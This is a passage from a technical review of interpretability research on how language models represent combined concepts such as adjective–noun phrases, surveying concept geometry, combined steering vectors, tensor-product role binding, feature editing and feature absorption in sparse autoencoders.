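Recognising the noun from its kinds was much easier. Given up to ten of the kinds people had listed, the models chose the right noun from 187 options between 84% and 98% of the time. They chose the right broad category, such as plants or vehicles, only 38% to 64% of the time, even though there were 12 options. One likely reason is that the name of a kind often contains the noun. For example, *abete di Natale* (Christmas tree) contains *abete* (fir) but not the word for "plant".

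To test typicality, Pedrotti and colleagues compared the probabilities of two sentences of the form "X is a type of Y", one naming the kind that people thought of most readily and the other the kind they thought of least readily. Llama 3.1 70B gave the first sentence a higher probability for 73% of nouns with up to five common kinds, but for only 61% of those with more than ten, where guessing would give 50% in both cases. This fits the weak typicality that Shani and colleagues found, though the probability of a sentence also depends on how common its words are.

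The models also invented modified nouns. Llama followed patterns such as "red fir" and "Douglas fir" to produce "white Scotch fir", which doesn't exist. Pedrotti and colleagues counted a phrase as invalid if it was missing from a large collection of Italian web text, which is too strict. "Hallway dresser" makes sense, and the geranium with oak leaves that they call implausible is a real plant (*Pelargonium quercifolium*). Even if some of the phrases are bad answers, they suggest that models can produce subcategories by attaching new modifiers to nouns, rather than only recalling a stored list of kinds. But they don't show where a model represents a hallway dresser in its vector space.

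### Categories with corners

In *The Geometry of Categorical and Hierarchical Concepts in Large Language Models*, Park, Choe and colleagues (2025) describe categories as polytopes, flat-sided shapes such as triangles and pyramids that can have any number of dimensions. They study a model's output vectors, one for each token. The model predicts the next token by comparing these vectors with its final hidden state.

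In this account, the vector for "animal" is one that makes animal words more likely when added to the hidden state, without affecting unrelated distinctions. The category of mammals, birds, reptiles and fish is a pyramid with those four concepts at its corners. Points inside the pyramid are mixtures of the four concepts, and the centre has no special role.

The account also covers hierarchies of concepts. Moving from "bird" to "mammal" should change which kind of animal the model is likely to mention, but not whether it mentions an animal. Park and colleagues derive from this that the step from "animal" to "mammal" is at right angles to the vector for "animal". They tested the prediction on more than 900 concepts in Gemma and Llama 3.

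Suppose "red apple" is related to "apple" as "mammal" is to "animal". Let **a** be the vector for "apple", **r** the vector for "red thing" and **x** the vector for "red apple". The right angle means that

(x − a) · a = 0, so x · a = a · a

The vector for "red apple", **x**, then has the same component along the "apple" direction as the vector for "apple", **a**, so x · a = a · a. Since a red apple is also a red thing, x · r = r · r as well, where **r** is the vector for "red". If **a** and **r** are at right angles, the sum a + r satisfies both equations, but so does a + r + e for any vector **e** at right angles to both. The geometry therefore allows the additive hypothesis without requiring it, since **e** could contain an interaction of any size.

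If **a** and **r** are not at right angles, the plain sum fails. Apples are often red, so suppose that both vectors have length 1 and that a · r = 0.25. Then (a + r) · a = 1.25, which is more than the required 1. The shortest vector that satisfies both equations is 0.8a + 0.8r. In general, the multiplier is 1/(1 + a · r). This simple rule predicts an interaction between the two words, because "red" adds less to nouns that already suggest redness.

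The equations also distinguish the classes of adjectives. A small elephant should satisfy the equation for "elephant" but not the one for "small thing". On the usual reading, a fake gun should have too low a value along the "gun" direction, but on Partee's view it should satisfy the equation for the widened meaning of "gun".

Nobody seems to have tested these predictions. The output vectors are unsuitable for a test because a phrase like "red apple" doesn't have one. A researcher would have to apply the equations to hidden states at the noun, where Park and colleagues' argument no longer guarantees that the equations hold.

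### Where the right angles come from

Even for single words, the significance of the right angles is disputed. *The Geometry of Feelings and Nonsense in Large Language Models*, a post on the forum LessWrong, reports that they occur almost everywhere, including where the theory gives no reason to expect them. *Intricacies of Feature Geometry in Large Language Models* makes the same criticism of the polytopes. One concern is that words for mammals are also words for animals, so the vectors estimated for the two concepts share data. The original researchers replied that when they split the data to remove this overlap, the right angles disappeared for shuffled vectors but remained for the real ones.

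Nava and Wyart (2026), in *Hierarchical Concept Geometry in Language Models Emerges from Word Co-occurrence*, accept that the pattern is real but propose a simpler cause. Words close together in a hierarchy of categories tend to occur near each other in text, and this tendency falls off roughly exponentially with distance in the hierarchy. They derive from this alone that the main directions in a set of word vectors first separate plants from animals, then finer groups such as birds and fish. The output vectors of Gemma 2B follow this order far better than shuffled vectors do.

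They then built artificial vectors using only the fitted exponential curve. The step from a category to a subcategory was nearly at right angles to the category in these vectors too. A language model could therefore have this geometry without any special mechanism for hierarchy.

Nava and Wyart's account also suggests a value for a · r. In its simplest version, the product of two word vectors reflects how much more often the words occur together than chance predicts. "Red" and "apple" presumably occur together more often than chance, so a · r should be above zero and the plain sum should overshoot. However, Nava and Wyart studied words outside any context and excluded candidate words with several meanings, so they didn't examine how a modifier changes a noun.

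### From members to categories in the middle layers

Sakata, Heinzerling and colleagues (2026), in *Linear Representations of Hierarchical Concepts in Language Models*, moved from output vectors to hidden states, which let them include names of several tokens, such as "Babe Ruth". They fitted linear maps from a member to its category, such as from Osaka to Japan, and used them to find a direction for each category. They compared this with simply averaging the members, which is the prototype method. These are the proportions of members that each method assigned to the right category in Llama 3.1 8B:

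| | Average of members | Linear map |
|---|---|---|
| Locations | 0.41 | 0.68 |
| Research topics | 0.29 | 0.52 |
| People | 0.47 | 0.89 |
| Organisations | 0.35 | 0.93 |
| Organisms | 0.44 | 0.72 |

Averages did much worse here than the 91% that Xu and colleagues reported, but the task was harder, with over 200 categories at some levels. Another explanation is that an average keeps everything the members have in common, including features unrelated to the category. The maps worked best when Sakata and colleagues restricted them to about 150–250 dimensions, out of several thousand. If typicality also depends on a small set of dimensions, a cosine over the whole vector could miss it, which is another reason to be cautious about the low correlations that Shani and colleagues found.

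The useful dimensions also differed between domains. Adding and subtracting category directions often changed the model's answers within a domain, but directions from one domain, such as locations, were much less effective in another, such as people. If adjectives behave similarly, the direction for "red" might differ between fruit and hair.

If the same method were applied to modified nouns, a map from "red apple" to "apple" could succeed just because "apple" is the last word of the phrase. Mapping "red apple" to "red thing" would be a better test.

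### Regions with focal points

The cognitive scientist Peter Gärdenfors combines points and regions in his theory of conceptual spaces. The dimensions of a conceptual space are qualities such as hue, brightness and size. A concept is a convex region of the space, meaning that anything between two members is also a member. For example, if two shades are both red, every shade between them is also red. The concept's prototype is the focal point of its region.

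Prototypes can also generate the regions. If every item belongs to the category with the nearest prototype, an item **x** belongs with prototype **p** and not with **q** when

|x − p|² < |x − q|², or equivalently x · (p − q) > (|p|² − |q|²)/2

The second form describes a half-space, which is everything on one side of a flat boundary. With many prototypes, each category is the overlap of several half-spaces and is therefore convex. The nearest-average rule of Xu and colleagues divides the space in exactly this way, so its success can't show whether a model holds categories as points or as regions.

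*The Lattice Representation Hypothesis of Large Language Models* (Xiong, 2026) models concepts directly with half-spaces, so that logical operations correspond to operations on regions. "Red apple" would be the overlap of the regions for "red" and "apple". This is a geometric version of the set-theoretic account of intersective adjectives, so it has the same problems with "fake gun" and with chess as a "sport which is a game".

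Gärdenfors can explain some other difficult cases, such as why red hair is closer to orange than a red car is. He shrinks the whole range of colours to fit the colours that hair can have, and "red" then refers to the reddest part of that smaller range. In vector terms, the shift that "red" causes would depend on the noun, which the additive hypothesis rules out. The shift would still follow a rule, so the new-point hypothesis would also be wrong.

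*Into the Rabbit Hull* (Fel, Wang and colleagues, 2025) applies a similar idea to DINOv2, a model trained on images without any text. They propose that the vector for a small patch of an image is a sum of mixtures. Each mixture is a weighted average of a few extreme examples, or archetypes, with positive weights that add up to 1. A patch showing a brown rabbit would combine one mixture close to "rabbit" among animals, another close to "brown" among colours and a third close to "fluffy" among textures. Since a mixture must lie between its archetypes, each concept is a bounded region, and a vector pushed too far in the "brown" direction would leave it.

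Part of Fel and colleagues' argument applies to language models too. Each attention head adds a weighted average of vectors, so attention produces sums of mixtures. In such a sum, the representation of a brown rabbit is additive if the mixture of colours doesn't depend on the animal. But the weights within a head must add up to 1, so more attention to "brown" leaves less for other words, and the small network after the attention step can also change the result. Fel and colleagues present the idea as a hypothesis with some supporting signs in DINOv2, and its application to phrases is only an analogy.

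### Evidence that includes modified nouns

Only two of these studies used phrases in a way directly relevant to modified concepts. Pedrotti and colleagues collected many modified nouns but examined only what models wrote and which sentences they assigned high probability. Xu and colleagues examined hidden states, but after whole definitions rather than at a modified noun. The other studies used plain nouns, names or images. *Language Models Represent and Transform Concepts with Shared Geometry* (2026) notes that most accounts of concept geometry treat concepts as static, which is a serious limitation for studying what a modifier changes.

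"Pet fish" would make a good direct test of whether models hold concepts as prototype points. Researchers could average a model's hidden states for guppies, goldfish and other pet fish, and check whether distance from that average predicts people's typicality ratings for "pet fish" better than distance from the average fish does. If so, they could fit a rule for combining vectors on other kinds of pet, and check whether it predicts the pet fish average from the vectors for "pet" and "fish". A model could fail the first step and still represent "pet fish" differently from "fish", because a concept's region can shrink or move even if distance from its centre doesn't predict typicality.

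## Steering and editing experiments on combined concepts

To find out whether a model uses the information that a probe finds, researchers change a hidden state and check whether the output changes as predicted. A predicted change is stronger evidence than a successful probe, because changing a direction that the model does not use should not affect the output. The evidence is not conclusive, because a large enough change can disrupt a model in ways that have little to do with how it normally works. Good experiments therefore also test random changes of the same size.

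### Making and adding a steering vector

Kang, Gurgurov and colleagues (2026), in *Compositional Multilingual and Behavioral Attribute Steering*, use the most common recipe. To get a vector for French, they run 260 French texts and 260 English ones through a model, average the hidden states at the last token of each set, and subtract:

v = mean(French) − mean(English)

They then scale v to a length of 1 and add it to the hidden state at one layer while the model answers an English prompt:

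new h = h + αv

The number α sets the strength of the push. Suppose the French average is (5, 2, 1) and the English average is (1, 2, 4). The difference is (4, 0, −3), which has a length of 5, so dividing by 5 gives v = (0.8, 0, −0.6). With α = 4, every hidden state at that layer moves by (3.2, 0, −2.4). The vector for conciseness comes from comparing 540 prompts with the same prompts followed by an instruction such as "Be concise".

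The method depends on the linear representation hypothesis, as *Mechanistic Interpretability for Neural Networks* (2026) points out. The subtraction also picks up every other difference between the two sets of text, so *Disentangling Steering Vectors* (2026) treats a steering vector as a composite and looks for the separate directions inside it.

### French and concise at once

Kang and colleagues tested combinations of steering vectors in two Llama 3.1 models and two Qwen2.5 models. They first chose a layer and a strength for each vector on its own. In the 8-billion-parameter Llama, they added the language vector at layer 6 with a strength of 4 and the conciseness vector at layer 14 with a strength of 6. The Qwen models, whose hidden states differ much more in size, needed strengths of 40 to 80. They then added both vectors in the same run and scored the answers to 70 prompts for language,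 brevity and relevance. They combined the three scores so that a low score on any one sharply lowered the total.

For nine languages, including French, combining the language vector with the conciseness vector usually worked less well than asking for a short answer in that language. The language vectors combined better with a third vector, which affects how the model handles requests it would normally refuse. That pair beat written instructions on average in all four models, as did all three vectors together. Written instructions were a weak baseline in these last two comparisons because the models often refused them.

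Kang and colleagues suggest that vectors combine well when they are nearly orthogonal (at right angles), because adding one then barely changes the hidden state's value along the other. The cosines between their three kinds of vector were close to zero, except for a slight positive correlation between language and conciseness, the pair that combined less well. But this correlation appeared in the late layers, and the researchers added both vectors in the first half of each network. It was also higher for languages that need more tokens for the same text, so it may have more to do with length than with overlap between the two concepts. The link between orthogonality and success is a reasonable guess, but it rests on only three pairs.

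### Vectors that cancel or reinforce each other

Some attributes overlap much more than language and conciseness do. *ORBIT* (Ghasemi, Ziashahabi and colleagues, 2026) measured steering vectors for tones of voice in a 3-billion-parameter Llama model. At layer 14, the vectors for "concise" and "expert" had a cosine similarity of −0.45, and those for "casual" and "empathetic" had a cosine similarity of 0.46. Vectors for personality traits also differed in length by a factor of up to 2.8 at layer 7.

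A short calculation shows why this matters. If one vector has length 1, the other has length L, and their cosine is c, then adding both moves the hidden state along the first by

1 + cL

instead of the intended 1. With equal lengths, the push towards "concise" falls to 0.55 and the push towards "casual" rises to 1.46. If the second vector were also 2.8 times as long, a cosine of −0.45 would give 1 − 1.26 = −0.26, and the model would move away from the first attribute. (The lengths and cosines come from different sets of attributes, so this last case is only an illustration.)

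ORBIT rotates the hidden state instead of adding vectors to it. The method finds a small subspace that contains the directions for all the chosen attributes, and splits the hidden state into a part inside the subspace and a part outside. It rotates the inside part towards a target direction without changing its length, and leaves the outside part unchanged. The target gives the most weight to the attributes that the current token's hidden state points away from most. For two attributes at right angles, an inside part of (−3, −4) points away from both, and the method rotates it to (3, 4). If a token's hidden state already points towards every attribute, the method doesn't change it.

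Another language model rated the answers from 0 to 10 for each attribute. With two attributes at once, the average ratings were as follows:

| | No steering | Sum of vectors | ORBIT |
|---|---|---|---|
| Tones, Llama 3.2 3B | 5.06 | 5.72 | 5.94 |
| Tones, Qwen2.5 7B | 5.07 | 6.00 | 6.44 |
| Tones, Llama 3.1 8B | 4.98 | 5.67 | 6.09 |
| Traits, Llama 3.2 3B | 1.76 | 2.50 | 4.03 |
| Traits, Qwen2.5 7B | 1.66 | 1.69 | 3.44 |
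| Traits, Llama 3.1 8B | 1.69 | 2.27 | 3.36 |

With three tones, the plain sum scored slightly higher than ORBIT in two of the three models, but it improved some tones at the expense of others. On a measure designed to be positive only when every attribute improves, the sum scored slightly below zero in all three models, while ORBIT scored above zero.

The comparison doesn't separate the effects of rotation and addition. Ghasemi and colleagues rotate hidden states throughout the network, whereas researchers can usually add vectors at only a few layers before the text becomes incoherent. ORBIT's best results with one or two attributes also combined rotation with a small added vector.

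### Four ways of combining writing preferences

Subbiah, Hall and McKeown (2026), in *On the Limits of Steering Vectors for Preference-Aligned Generation*, made steering vectors for 36 writing preferences, such as rhyme, emojis and a formal tone. They compared four ways of applying two of them at once:

- Orthogonalized: remove from the second vector whatever overlaps with the first, then add them.
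- Different layers: add each vector at its own layer.
- Tuned mean: multiply each vector by its own best strength and average the results.
- Unit norm: scale both vectors to the same length, average them, and use one shared strength.

A language model scored the answers from 0 to 100 for coherence and for how well they expressed each preference. The table shows how much the preference scores dropped compared with using one vector at a time.

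| | Qwen2.5 7B, drop | Qwen2.5 7B, coherence | Llama 3.1 8B, drop | Llama 3.1 8B, coherence |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Orthogonalized | 28.5 | 36.8 | 15.7 | 56.0 |
| Different layers | 26.6 | 40.5 | 18.9 | 47.7 |
| Tuned mean | 29.9 | 47.9 | 19.9 | 65.0 |
| Unit norm, layer 16 | 40.1 | 97.0 | 25.7 | 94.5 |
| Unit norm, layer 20 | 20.1 | 75.9 | 22.7 | 87.6 |

Subbiah and colleagues required a coherence score of at least 75, and only the unit norm method reached it. Orthogonalizing the vectors before adding them did not raise the score to 75, which counts against the idea that vectors can be combined by addition as long as they are orthogonal.

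Adding the vectors at different layers also worked badly, which appears to conflict with the results of Kang and colleagues. One likely reason is that Kang and colleagues added the language vector much earlier than the other vectors. Subbiah and colleagues tried only layers 16 and 20, and if both vectors worked best at the same layer, they moved one down by a single layer, so their two vectors were never more than four layers apart.

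With four preferences at once, most methods scored zero or below on a scale from −2 to 2. Dilution may explain part of this drop. The unit norm method averages the vectors, so each of four vectors gets half the weight that each of two gets, unless the researcher raises the shared strength. The method's output became more coherent as the number of vectors increased, which is consistent with each vector having a weaker effect.

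### Two attributes of a text and one attribute of an object

Even perfect results in these experiments would not show that a model can build "red apple" by adding vectors. "French" and "concise" both describe the whole answer, so the model does not have to track which attribute belongs to what. It does have to track this in "a red apple and a green car". The vectors for "red", "apple", "green" and "car" have the same sum there as in "a green apple and a red car", so the sum alone cannot distinguish the two phrases.

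Cognitive scientists call this the binding problem. A model can partly avoid it by adding "red" to the hidden state at "apple" and "green" to the hidden state at "car". But for a later token, such as the full stop, to represent the whole phrase, its hidden state must record which colour goes with which object. *Tensor Methods for Language Models* (2026) describes the same limitation in standard sparse autoencoders, which cannot distinguish a compound concept from its parts merely occurring together.

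Most steering doesn't target a particular noun. ORBIT, for instance, changes each token of the answer as the model generates it. A "red" vector added this way might make a model write about red things without making a particular apple red.

### Fillers, roles and tensor products

McCoy, Soulos and colleagues (2026), in *The Emergent Symbolic Structure of Artificial Neural Networks*, come closer to testing modification. They use the tensor product representation, which Zhang and McCoy also tested on simple sentences. A filler is an element such as "clever", and a role is the position it occupies, such as "adjective of the subject". Each filler and each role has its own vector. The tensor product multiplies every entry of the filler's vector by every entry of the role's vector. The representation of a sentence is the sum of the tensor products for all its filler-role pairs.

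As a made-up example, let "clever" be (2, 1) and "kind" be (1, 3), and let the role vectors be (1, 0) for the subject's adjective and (0, 1) for the object's adjective. The adjectives then contribute the following:

| Sentence | Sum of the adjectives | Sum of the tensor products |
|---|---|---|
| The clever doctor helped the kind lawyer | (3, 4) | (2, 1, 1, 3) |
| The kind doctor helped the clever lawyer | (3, 4) | (1, 3, 2, 1) |

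With these role vectors, the product simply writes the subject's adjective in the first two places and the object's adjective in the last two. McCoy and colleagues also allow a linear map W and a constant b:

h = W(f₁ ⊗ r₁ + f₂ ⊗ r₂ + …) + b

where f stands for a filler, r for its role, and ⊗ for the tensor product. In a real network, the map and longer role vectors would hide the separate places, but a linear calculation can still recover each filler exactly if the role vectors are independent and the map loses nothing.

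The scheme is still additive, because "clever" as the subject's adjective contributes the same vector whether the subject is a doctor or a spy.

### Moving an adjective from one noun to another

McCoy and colleagues fitted this formula to GPT-OSS-20b, an open-weight model from OpenAI, on six tasks: arithmetic, syllogisms, predicting the output of short programs, and rewriting sentences in the passive, in the present tense or as questions. Their best version treats each token's hidden state as a sum of one term for that token and one for every token before it. When they replaced the hidden states for the input with these fitted sums at every layer, average accuracy stayed within 2.4 percentage points of the original model's on every task.

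They then edited individual terms. In one example, the model has to put "The economists stopped the polite tourists" into the present tense. The edit is

h − W(polite ⊗ object's adjective) + W(polite ⊗ subject's adjective)

They apply it at every token that should reflect the adjective, in every layer. If it works, the model writes that the polite economists stop the tourists, although the input still has "polite" before "tourists". The average accuracy in this task was 0.980 for adjectives moved from the object to the subject.

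The average score over all their edits to GPT-OSS was 0.903. This average covers 31 kinds of edit across the six tasks, with 100 trials of each kind, so it is not specific to adjectives. Some edits replaced a number in a sum or changed which function a program called. Others moved a letter from one list to another (0.950) or a prepositional phrase to a different noun (0.892).

An edit like this might only tell the model to move a word a few places to the left or right. To check, McCoy and colleagues compared two changes that both move "popular" from the fifth word to the eighth:

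1. "The dancer behind the popular tutor recognizes the librarian" becomes "The dancer behind the tutor recognizes the popular librarian".
2. "The dancer recognizes the popular tutor behind the librarian" becomes "The dancer recognizes the tutor behind the popular librarian".

In this comparison, the vector for each change always worked on its own sentence type and never on the other. If only the word's position mattered, each vector would have worked on both. Across eight such comparisons, accuracy was 0.94 to 1.00 when the vector matched the sentence and 0 to 0.61 when it didn't. The highest mismatched scores came from sentences with relative clauses, so linear position may still play some part.

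Editing only the token being replaced or moved was nearly enough to change which word the model used, but not to change the word's role. Information about which noun an adjective modifies therefore seems to be spread over several tokens, so measuring the interaction only at the noun could miss some of it.

McCoy and colleagues also tested whether the model stores each word in each role as a separate unit. They fitted the formula without certain pairs, such as a particular noun as the subject, and then tested it on sentences containing several of the missing pairs. If the pairs were separate units, the formula could do no better than guessing which leftover word belongs in which gap, which would be right one time in six with three missing pairs. The formula did substantially better than guessing as the number of missing pairs grew, in every task except arithmetic. In the sentence-rewriting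 tasks, the missing pairs were nouns in particular positions, so the experiment did not test new adjective–noun combinations.

A more serious limit is that none of the rewriting tasks depends on what the phrase means. To put a sentence into the present tense, the model has to place "polite" correctly, but it doesn't have to represent how a polite economist behaves. The edited hidden states could therefore lack any interaction between "polite" and "economist" without lowering the score.

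Whatever the sum leaves out may even make the words of a sentence harder to recover. McCoy and colleagues trained a separate network to reconstruct complex sentences from the hidden state at the full stop. For the middle layer of GPT-OSS, the network was 71% accurate with the real hidden states and 96% accurate with the fitted sums. The researchers suggest that the model's own representation is a noisy version of the sum, but they also consider it possible that the deviations from the sum help the model with less rule-like parts of language. Any meaning specific to a phrase like "peeled apple" would be among those deviations.

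### Nigeria's language

"Nigeria's language" is like a modified noun in that "Nigeria" narrows what "language" refers to, and the answer depends on both. In *Sparse Feature Coactivation Reveals Causal Semantic Modules in Large Language Models*, Deng, Hu and colleagues (2026) edited concepts and relations of this kind in Gemma 2 2B. They looked for groups of SAE latents, spread over several layers, whose activations rise and fall together across the tokens of a prompt, and left out latents that are active in many unrelated texts.

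In a typical experiment, the prompt asks for the capital of China. The researchers switch off the groups for "China" and "capital" and turn up the groups for "Nigeria" and "language". If the edit works, the model answers "English". The success rates were as follows:

| | Concept changed | Relation changed | Both changed | Both, if the two edits were independent |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Facts about countries | 96% | 93% | 90% | 89% |
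| Translating words | 75% | 98% | 64% | 74% |
| Transforming verbs | 48% | 23% | 19% | 11% |

The last column is the product of the first two. For countries, changing both parts worked about as often as expected if the two edits didn't interfere with each other. The figure for verbs is an average of very different rates. Changing both the verb and the relation worked 79% of the time when the new relation was the first letter, but never when it was the antonym or the past tense. Some failures mixed old and new instructions. When the researchers tried to switch the model from giving the antonym of "break" to capitalizing "include", it wrote "Exclude", a capitalized antonym of "include".

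Deng and colleagues also repeated the country experiment with only the single most influential latent for each part. Success fell to 83% for concepts or relations alone and 75% for both together, so this model represents even a country with more than one latent.

The edit contains nothing specific to the pair "Nigeria" and "language", but the model still produces an answer specific to that pair. This is good evidence that a model can compute pair-specific information from separately supplied parts. The parts are not simply added together at a single layer, since most country groups begin in the first layer and the relation groups are mainly in the later ones. The prompt already has the structure of a request for a fact about a country, so the edits change the fillers but keep the roles. The experiment was small, with 10 countries, 11 words and 8 verbs, and the researchers chose some of the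 groups by hand.

### Directions for phrases like "black hole"

Researchers can also get a vector for a whole phrase without building it from the individual words. Gong, Huang and Wang (2026), in *Verbalizing Multi-Token Concepts in LLMs*, put the phrase in a fixed prompt that contains an instruction to remember a concept, followed by an unrelated fact about France. They take the hidden states during the unrelated fact, subtract the usual hidden states at those positions, and average the differences. The resulting vector reflects the information the model retains after processing the phrase.

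The method was tested on 500 words that are normally one token, each split into two, such as "air" and "port" for "airport". Across five models, the vector from the split word was closest to the direction for the original word in 98.0% to 99.8% of cases. Using the first piece alone or the average of the two pieces worked in at most 66.8% of cases.

Plain averaging clearly fails here, but this doesn't refute the additive hypothesis, which allows "air" to contribute something other than its ordinary word vector. The model has also learned "airport" as a word, so the test may measure recognition of familiar words more than the combining of concepts.

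Gong and colleagues then used the vectors to change what a model was thinking about on the way to an answer. One prompt asks for the boundary around an object whose gravity traps light. The model has to get from "black hole", which the prompt doesn't mention, to "event horizon". The researchers removed the vector for the unstated concept and added one for a different concept. They counted a clean swap when the new answer entered the model's ten most probable tokens and the old one left them. These were the success rates over 2,400 trials per model, using the first of two versions of the method:

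| | Llama 3.1 8B | Llama 3.3 70B |
|---|---|---|
| Remove the old concept and add the new one | 38.2% | 59.0% |
| Add only | 22.2% | 54.9% |
| Remove only | 1.7% | 1.5% |
| Add a random vector of the same size | 1.6% | 0.8% |

The low rate for random vectors makes it unlikely that the edits worked just by disrupting the model. But success varied widely, and the same edit produced a clean swap in only 15.7% of trials with Qwen3.6 27B.

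A usable vector for a whole phrase is compatible with the additive hypothesis, the new-point hypothesis and a rule that depends on both words. To compare these possibilities directly, a researcher could use the same method to derive vectors for "red apple", "green apple", "red car" and "green car", predict the fourth from the other three, and check whether the predicted vector works as well as the derived one at changing the model's answers.

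### A sum of words in their roles

These edits support the view that a combined concept is represented as a sum of parts already bound to their roles. "Red" contributes as the adjective of a particular noun in the sentence, and "apple" contributes as that noun. The evidence comes mainly from McCoy and colleagues, because their edits changed which noun an adjective modified while keeping the words the same. Steering a text to be French and concise doesn't test whether parts are bound to roles, and Deng and colleagues left the roles unchanged.

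It is still unclear whether such a sum of words in their roles is enough for phrases whose meaning depends on the particular pair of words. One could test this by moving "fake" from "watch" to "gun" in a model's hidden states for "The man with the fake watch picked up the gun", then asking the model which of the two objects works. If it answered that the watch works and the gun doesn't, the sum would have been enough for its later layers to compute how "fake" changes the meaning of each noun.

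## Why sparse dictionaries may merge adjective and noun into one entry

An SAE may learn a single latent for "red triangle" even when the hidden state is just a vector for "red" plus a vector for "triangle". This is largely because of the SAE's training loss.

### Encoder, decoder and loss

An SAE has two halves. The encoder turns a hidden state x into a list of activations f, one for each latent, and the decoder turns the list back into an approximation of x:

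f = σ(W_enc x + b_enc)

x̂ = W_dec f + b_dec

Training sets the matrices W and the constants b. The function σ replaces negative numbers with zero, and in some versions small positive numbers too, so most latents are inactive. Each column of W_dec is the direction of one latent. The reconstruction x̂ is the sum of the active latents' directions, each multiplied by that latent's activation, plus a constant.

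Martin-Linares and Ling (2026), in *Attribution-Guided Distillation of Matryoshka Sparse Autoencoders*, write the training loss as

loss = |x − x̂|² + λ × sparsity(f)

The first term is the reconstruction error. The sparsity term is often the sum of the activations, and λ sets its weight. Some SAEs instead limit how many latents can be active at once. Researchers usually fix the length of every latent's direction at 1, because otherwise training could shrink the penalty by making the activations tiny and the directions very long.

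Martin-Linares and Ling point out that only the reconstruction term is directly tied to the language model. Researchers add the sparsity term because they hope sparse dictionaries will be easier to interpret.

### What a merged latent saves

Suppose that "red" is the direction (1, 0), "triangle" is (0, 1), and the hidden state for "red triangle" is their sum, (1, 1). Both of these dictionaries reconstruct it exactly:

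| | Two separate latents | One "red triangle" latent |
|---|---|---|
| Directions | (1, 0) and (0, 1) | (0.71, 0.71) |
| Activations | 1 and 1 | 1.41 |
| Summed activation | 2 | 1.41 |
| Active latents | 2 | 1 |

The merged latent is sparser by either measure, and the difference grows with the number of properties. For n properties at right angles, the total activation is n with separate latents and √n with a merged one. A small red wooden triangle combines four properties, so merging them would reduce the total from 4 to 2.

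Merging reduces summed activation less if the directions overlap. If "red" and "apple" have a cosine similarity of 0.25, their sum has a length of about 1.58, so merging lowers summed activation by 0.42 instead of 0.59. Merging still halves the number of active latents, which is what matters in an SAE with a fixed limit on that number.

Merging requires a larger dictionary. Ten colours and ten shapes need only 20 latents if represented separately, but 100 if every combination has its own. An SAE with limited room should therefore merge common pairs such as "red apple" before rare ones such as "magenta watermelon". A merged latent also fixes the ratio between its parts. If the hidden state is (1, 0.5), the "red triangle" latent alone can get no closer than (0.75, 0.75).

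### Composed latents in a toy model

Anders, Neo and colleagues (2024), in *Sparse autoencoders find composed features in small toy models*, tested whether SAEs merge features, using a tiny network whose true features they knew. Each input combined one feature from each of two pairs, like one of two colours with one of two shapes. The network compressed these four features into two numbers, with the "colours" at opposite ends of one axis and the "shapes" at opposite ends of the other. The entries of a correct dictionary would have pointed along these axes, but most of the SAEs learned the four diagonals, each of which represents one colour with one shape.

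The experiments varied the learning rate, λ, and whether the two features in an input always had the same strength. With equal strengths, only one of the five SAEs in the main example found any true features. When the strengths varied independently, almost all the SAEs learned clean diagonals. A few found true features at high learning rates and low λ, but other SAEs reached a lower loss with diagonals.

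Independent strengths unexpectedly made the diagonals cleaner, and the reason is still unclear, but the penalty is lower for diagonals in this case too. Two neighbouring diagonals can together reproduce an input such as (1, 0.5) with activations of 1.06 and 0.35. This gives a penalty of 1.41, compared with 1.5 for the true features. If both strengths are spread evenly between 0 and 1, the average penalty is 0.94 for the diagonals and 1 for the true features.

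When 75% of inputs contained just one feature, separate latents returned, but only some of the time. More of the lowest-loss SAEs then found true features, but no learning rate or λ made this reliable. By the same rough calculation, the average penalty was now about 0.63 for the true features and 0.77 for the diagonals. The penalty therefore doesn't explain the diagonals that remained, and some of the SAEs may have got stuck during training. Penalising latents for pointing in similar directions didn't help, because the diagonals are exactly as far apart as the true features.

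This experiment is unusually favourable to merging because two colours and two shapes make four features and four pairs, so storing the pairs needs no more dictionary entries than storing the features. Anders and colleagues expect separate latents to return when there are many colours and shapes. *Beyond a Bag of Features* (Bolik, Stöpler and Andrzejak, 2026) found that, in a toy model with 70 features, wide enough SAEs activate nearly the same latents for a pair as for its two parts, but did not find this in real phrases.

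### Absorption

Merging needs no extra room when one feature always comes with another. Chanin, Wilken-Smith and colleagues (2024), in *A is for Absorption*, use the word "short", which always starts with S. Suppose a model has one direction for "short" and another for "starts with S". An SAE could activate a latent for each, or it could do the following:

| | When it is active | Its direction |
|---|---|---|
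| General latent | on words that start with S, except "short" | "starts with S" |
| Specific latent | on "short" | "short" plus "starts with S" |

The reconstruction is still perfect and the dictionary still has two entries, but the word "short" now needs only one active latent. Chanin and colleagues call this feature absorption. They proved that it lowers the loss whenever one feature implies another in this way.

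They also produced absorption in a toy model with four features and four latents. When the features occurred independently, the SAE recovered all four exactly. When one feature occurred only alongside another, the SAE absorbed the general feature into the specific one and left the two unrelated features alone. The independent features usually occurred without each other, whereas every input in Anders and colleagues' main experiments contained two. So how often two features occur apart seems to matter a great deal.

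Chanin and colleagues found the same pattern in Gemma 2 2B. One latent was active on most words that start with S, but on "short" a latent for that word was active instead. Its direction was only about a fifth as close to the "starts with S" direction as the general latent's was, but the latent was about five times as active, so it contributed a similar amount of "starts with S". Switching it off made the model worse at naming the first letter, but had no significant effect once the researchers had removed the "starts with S" part of its direction.

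Absorption occurred in every language-model SAE in the study, including hundreds that other researchers had released, and was more common in larger and sparser dictionaries. The study's measure probably underestimates absorption, because it counts only cases in which the general latent is completely inactive and a single other latent clearly dominates.

Modified nouns are natural candidates for absorption. Every red apple is an apple, so a "red apple" latent could absorb the "apple" direction, leaving the "apple" latent inactive on red apples. Someone who looked only at the active latents might conclude that the model doesn't represent a red apple as an apple, even though the "apple" direction is still in its hidden state.

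### New combinations of known concepts

An SAE could also make errors because its encoder estimates in one step which few dictionary entries add up to a hidden state. This is a hard problem, and the encoder relies on a rule it learned from the combinations that occurred in training. A slower method starts afresh for each hidden state and repeatedly adjusts the activations until a few entries reproduce that state.

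*Stop Probing, Start Coding* (Barin-Pacela, Joshi and colleagues, 2026) compared these approaches on artificial data. Each vector was a sum of known concepts, and there were more concepts than dimensions. The training data left out certain combinations. For instance, it might pair concept 1 with 2, and 2 with 3, but never 1 with 3. The test was to detect concept 1 when it was paired with 3. Similarly, a probe for "red" trained only on red apples and green cars might learn to detect apples, and then fail on a red car.

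Linear probes often failed on the new combinations, even though the vectors encoded the concepts linearly. With a million concepts and 100 active at once, a linear readout would need about 20,000 dimensions to recover them, while a nonlinear method would need about 920. A typical hidden state has around 4,000 dimensions.

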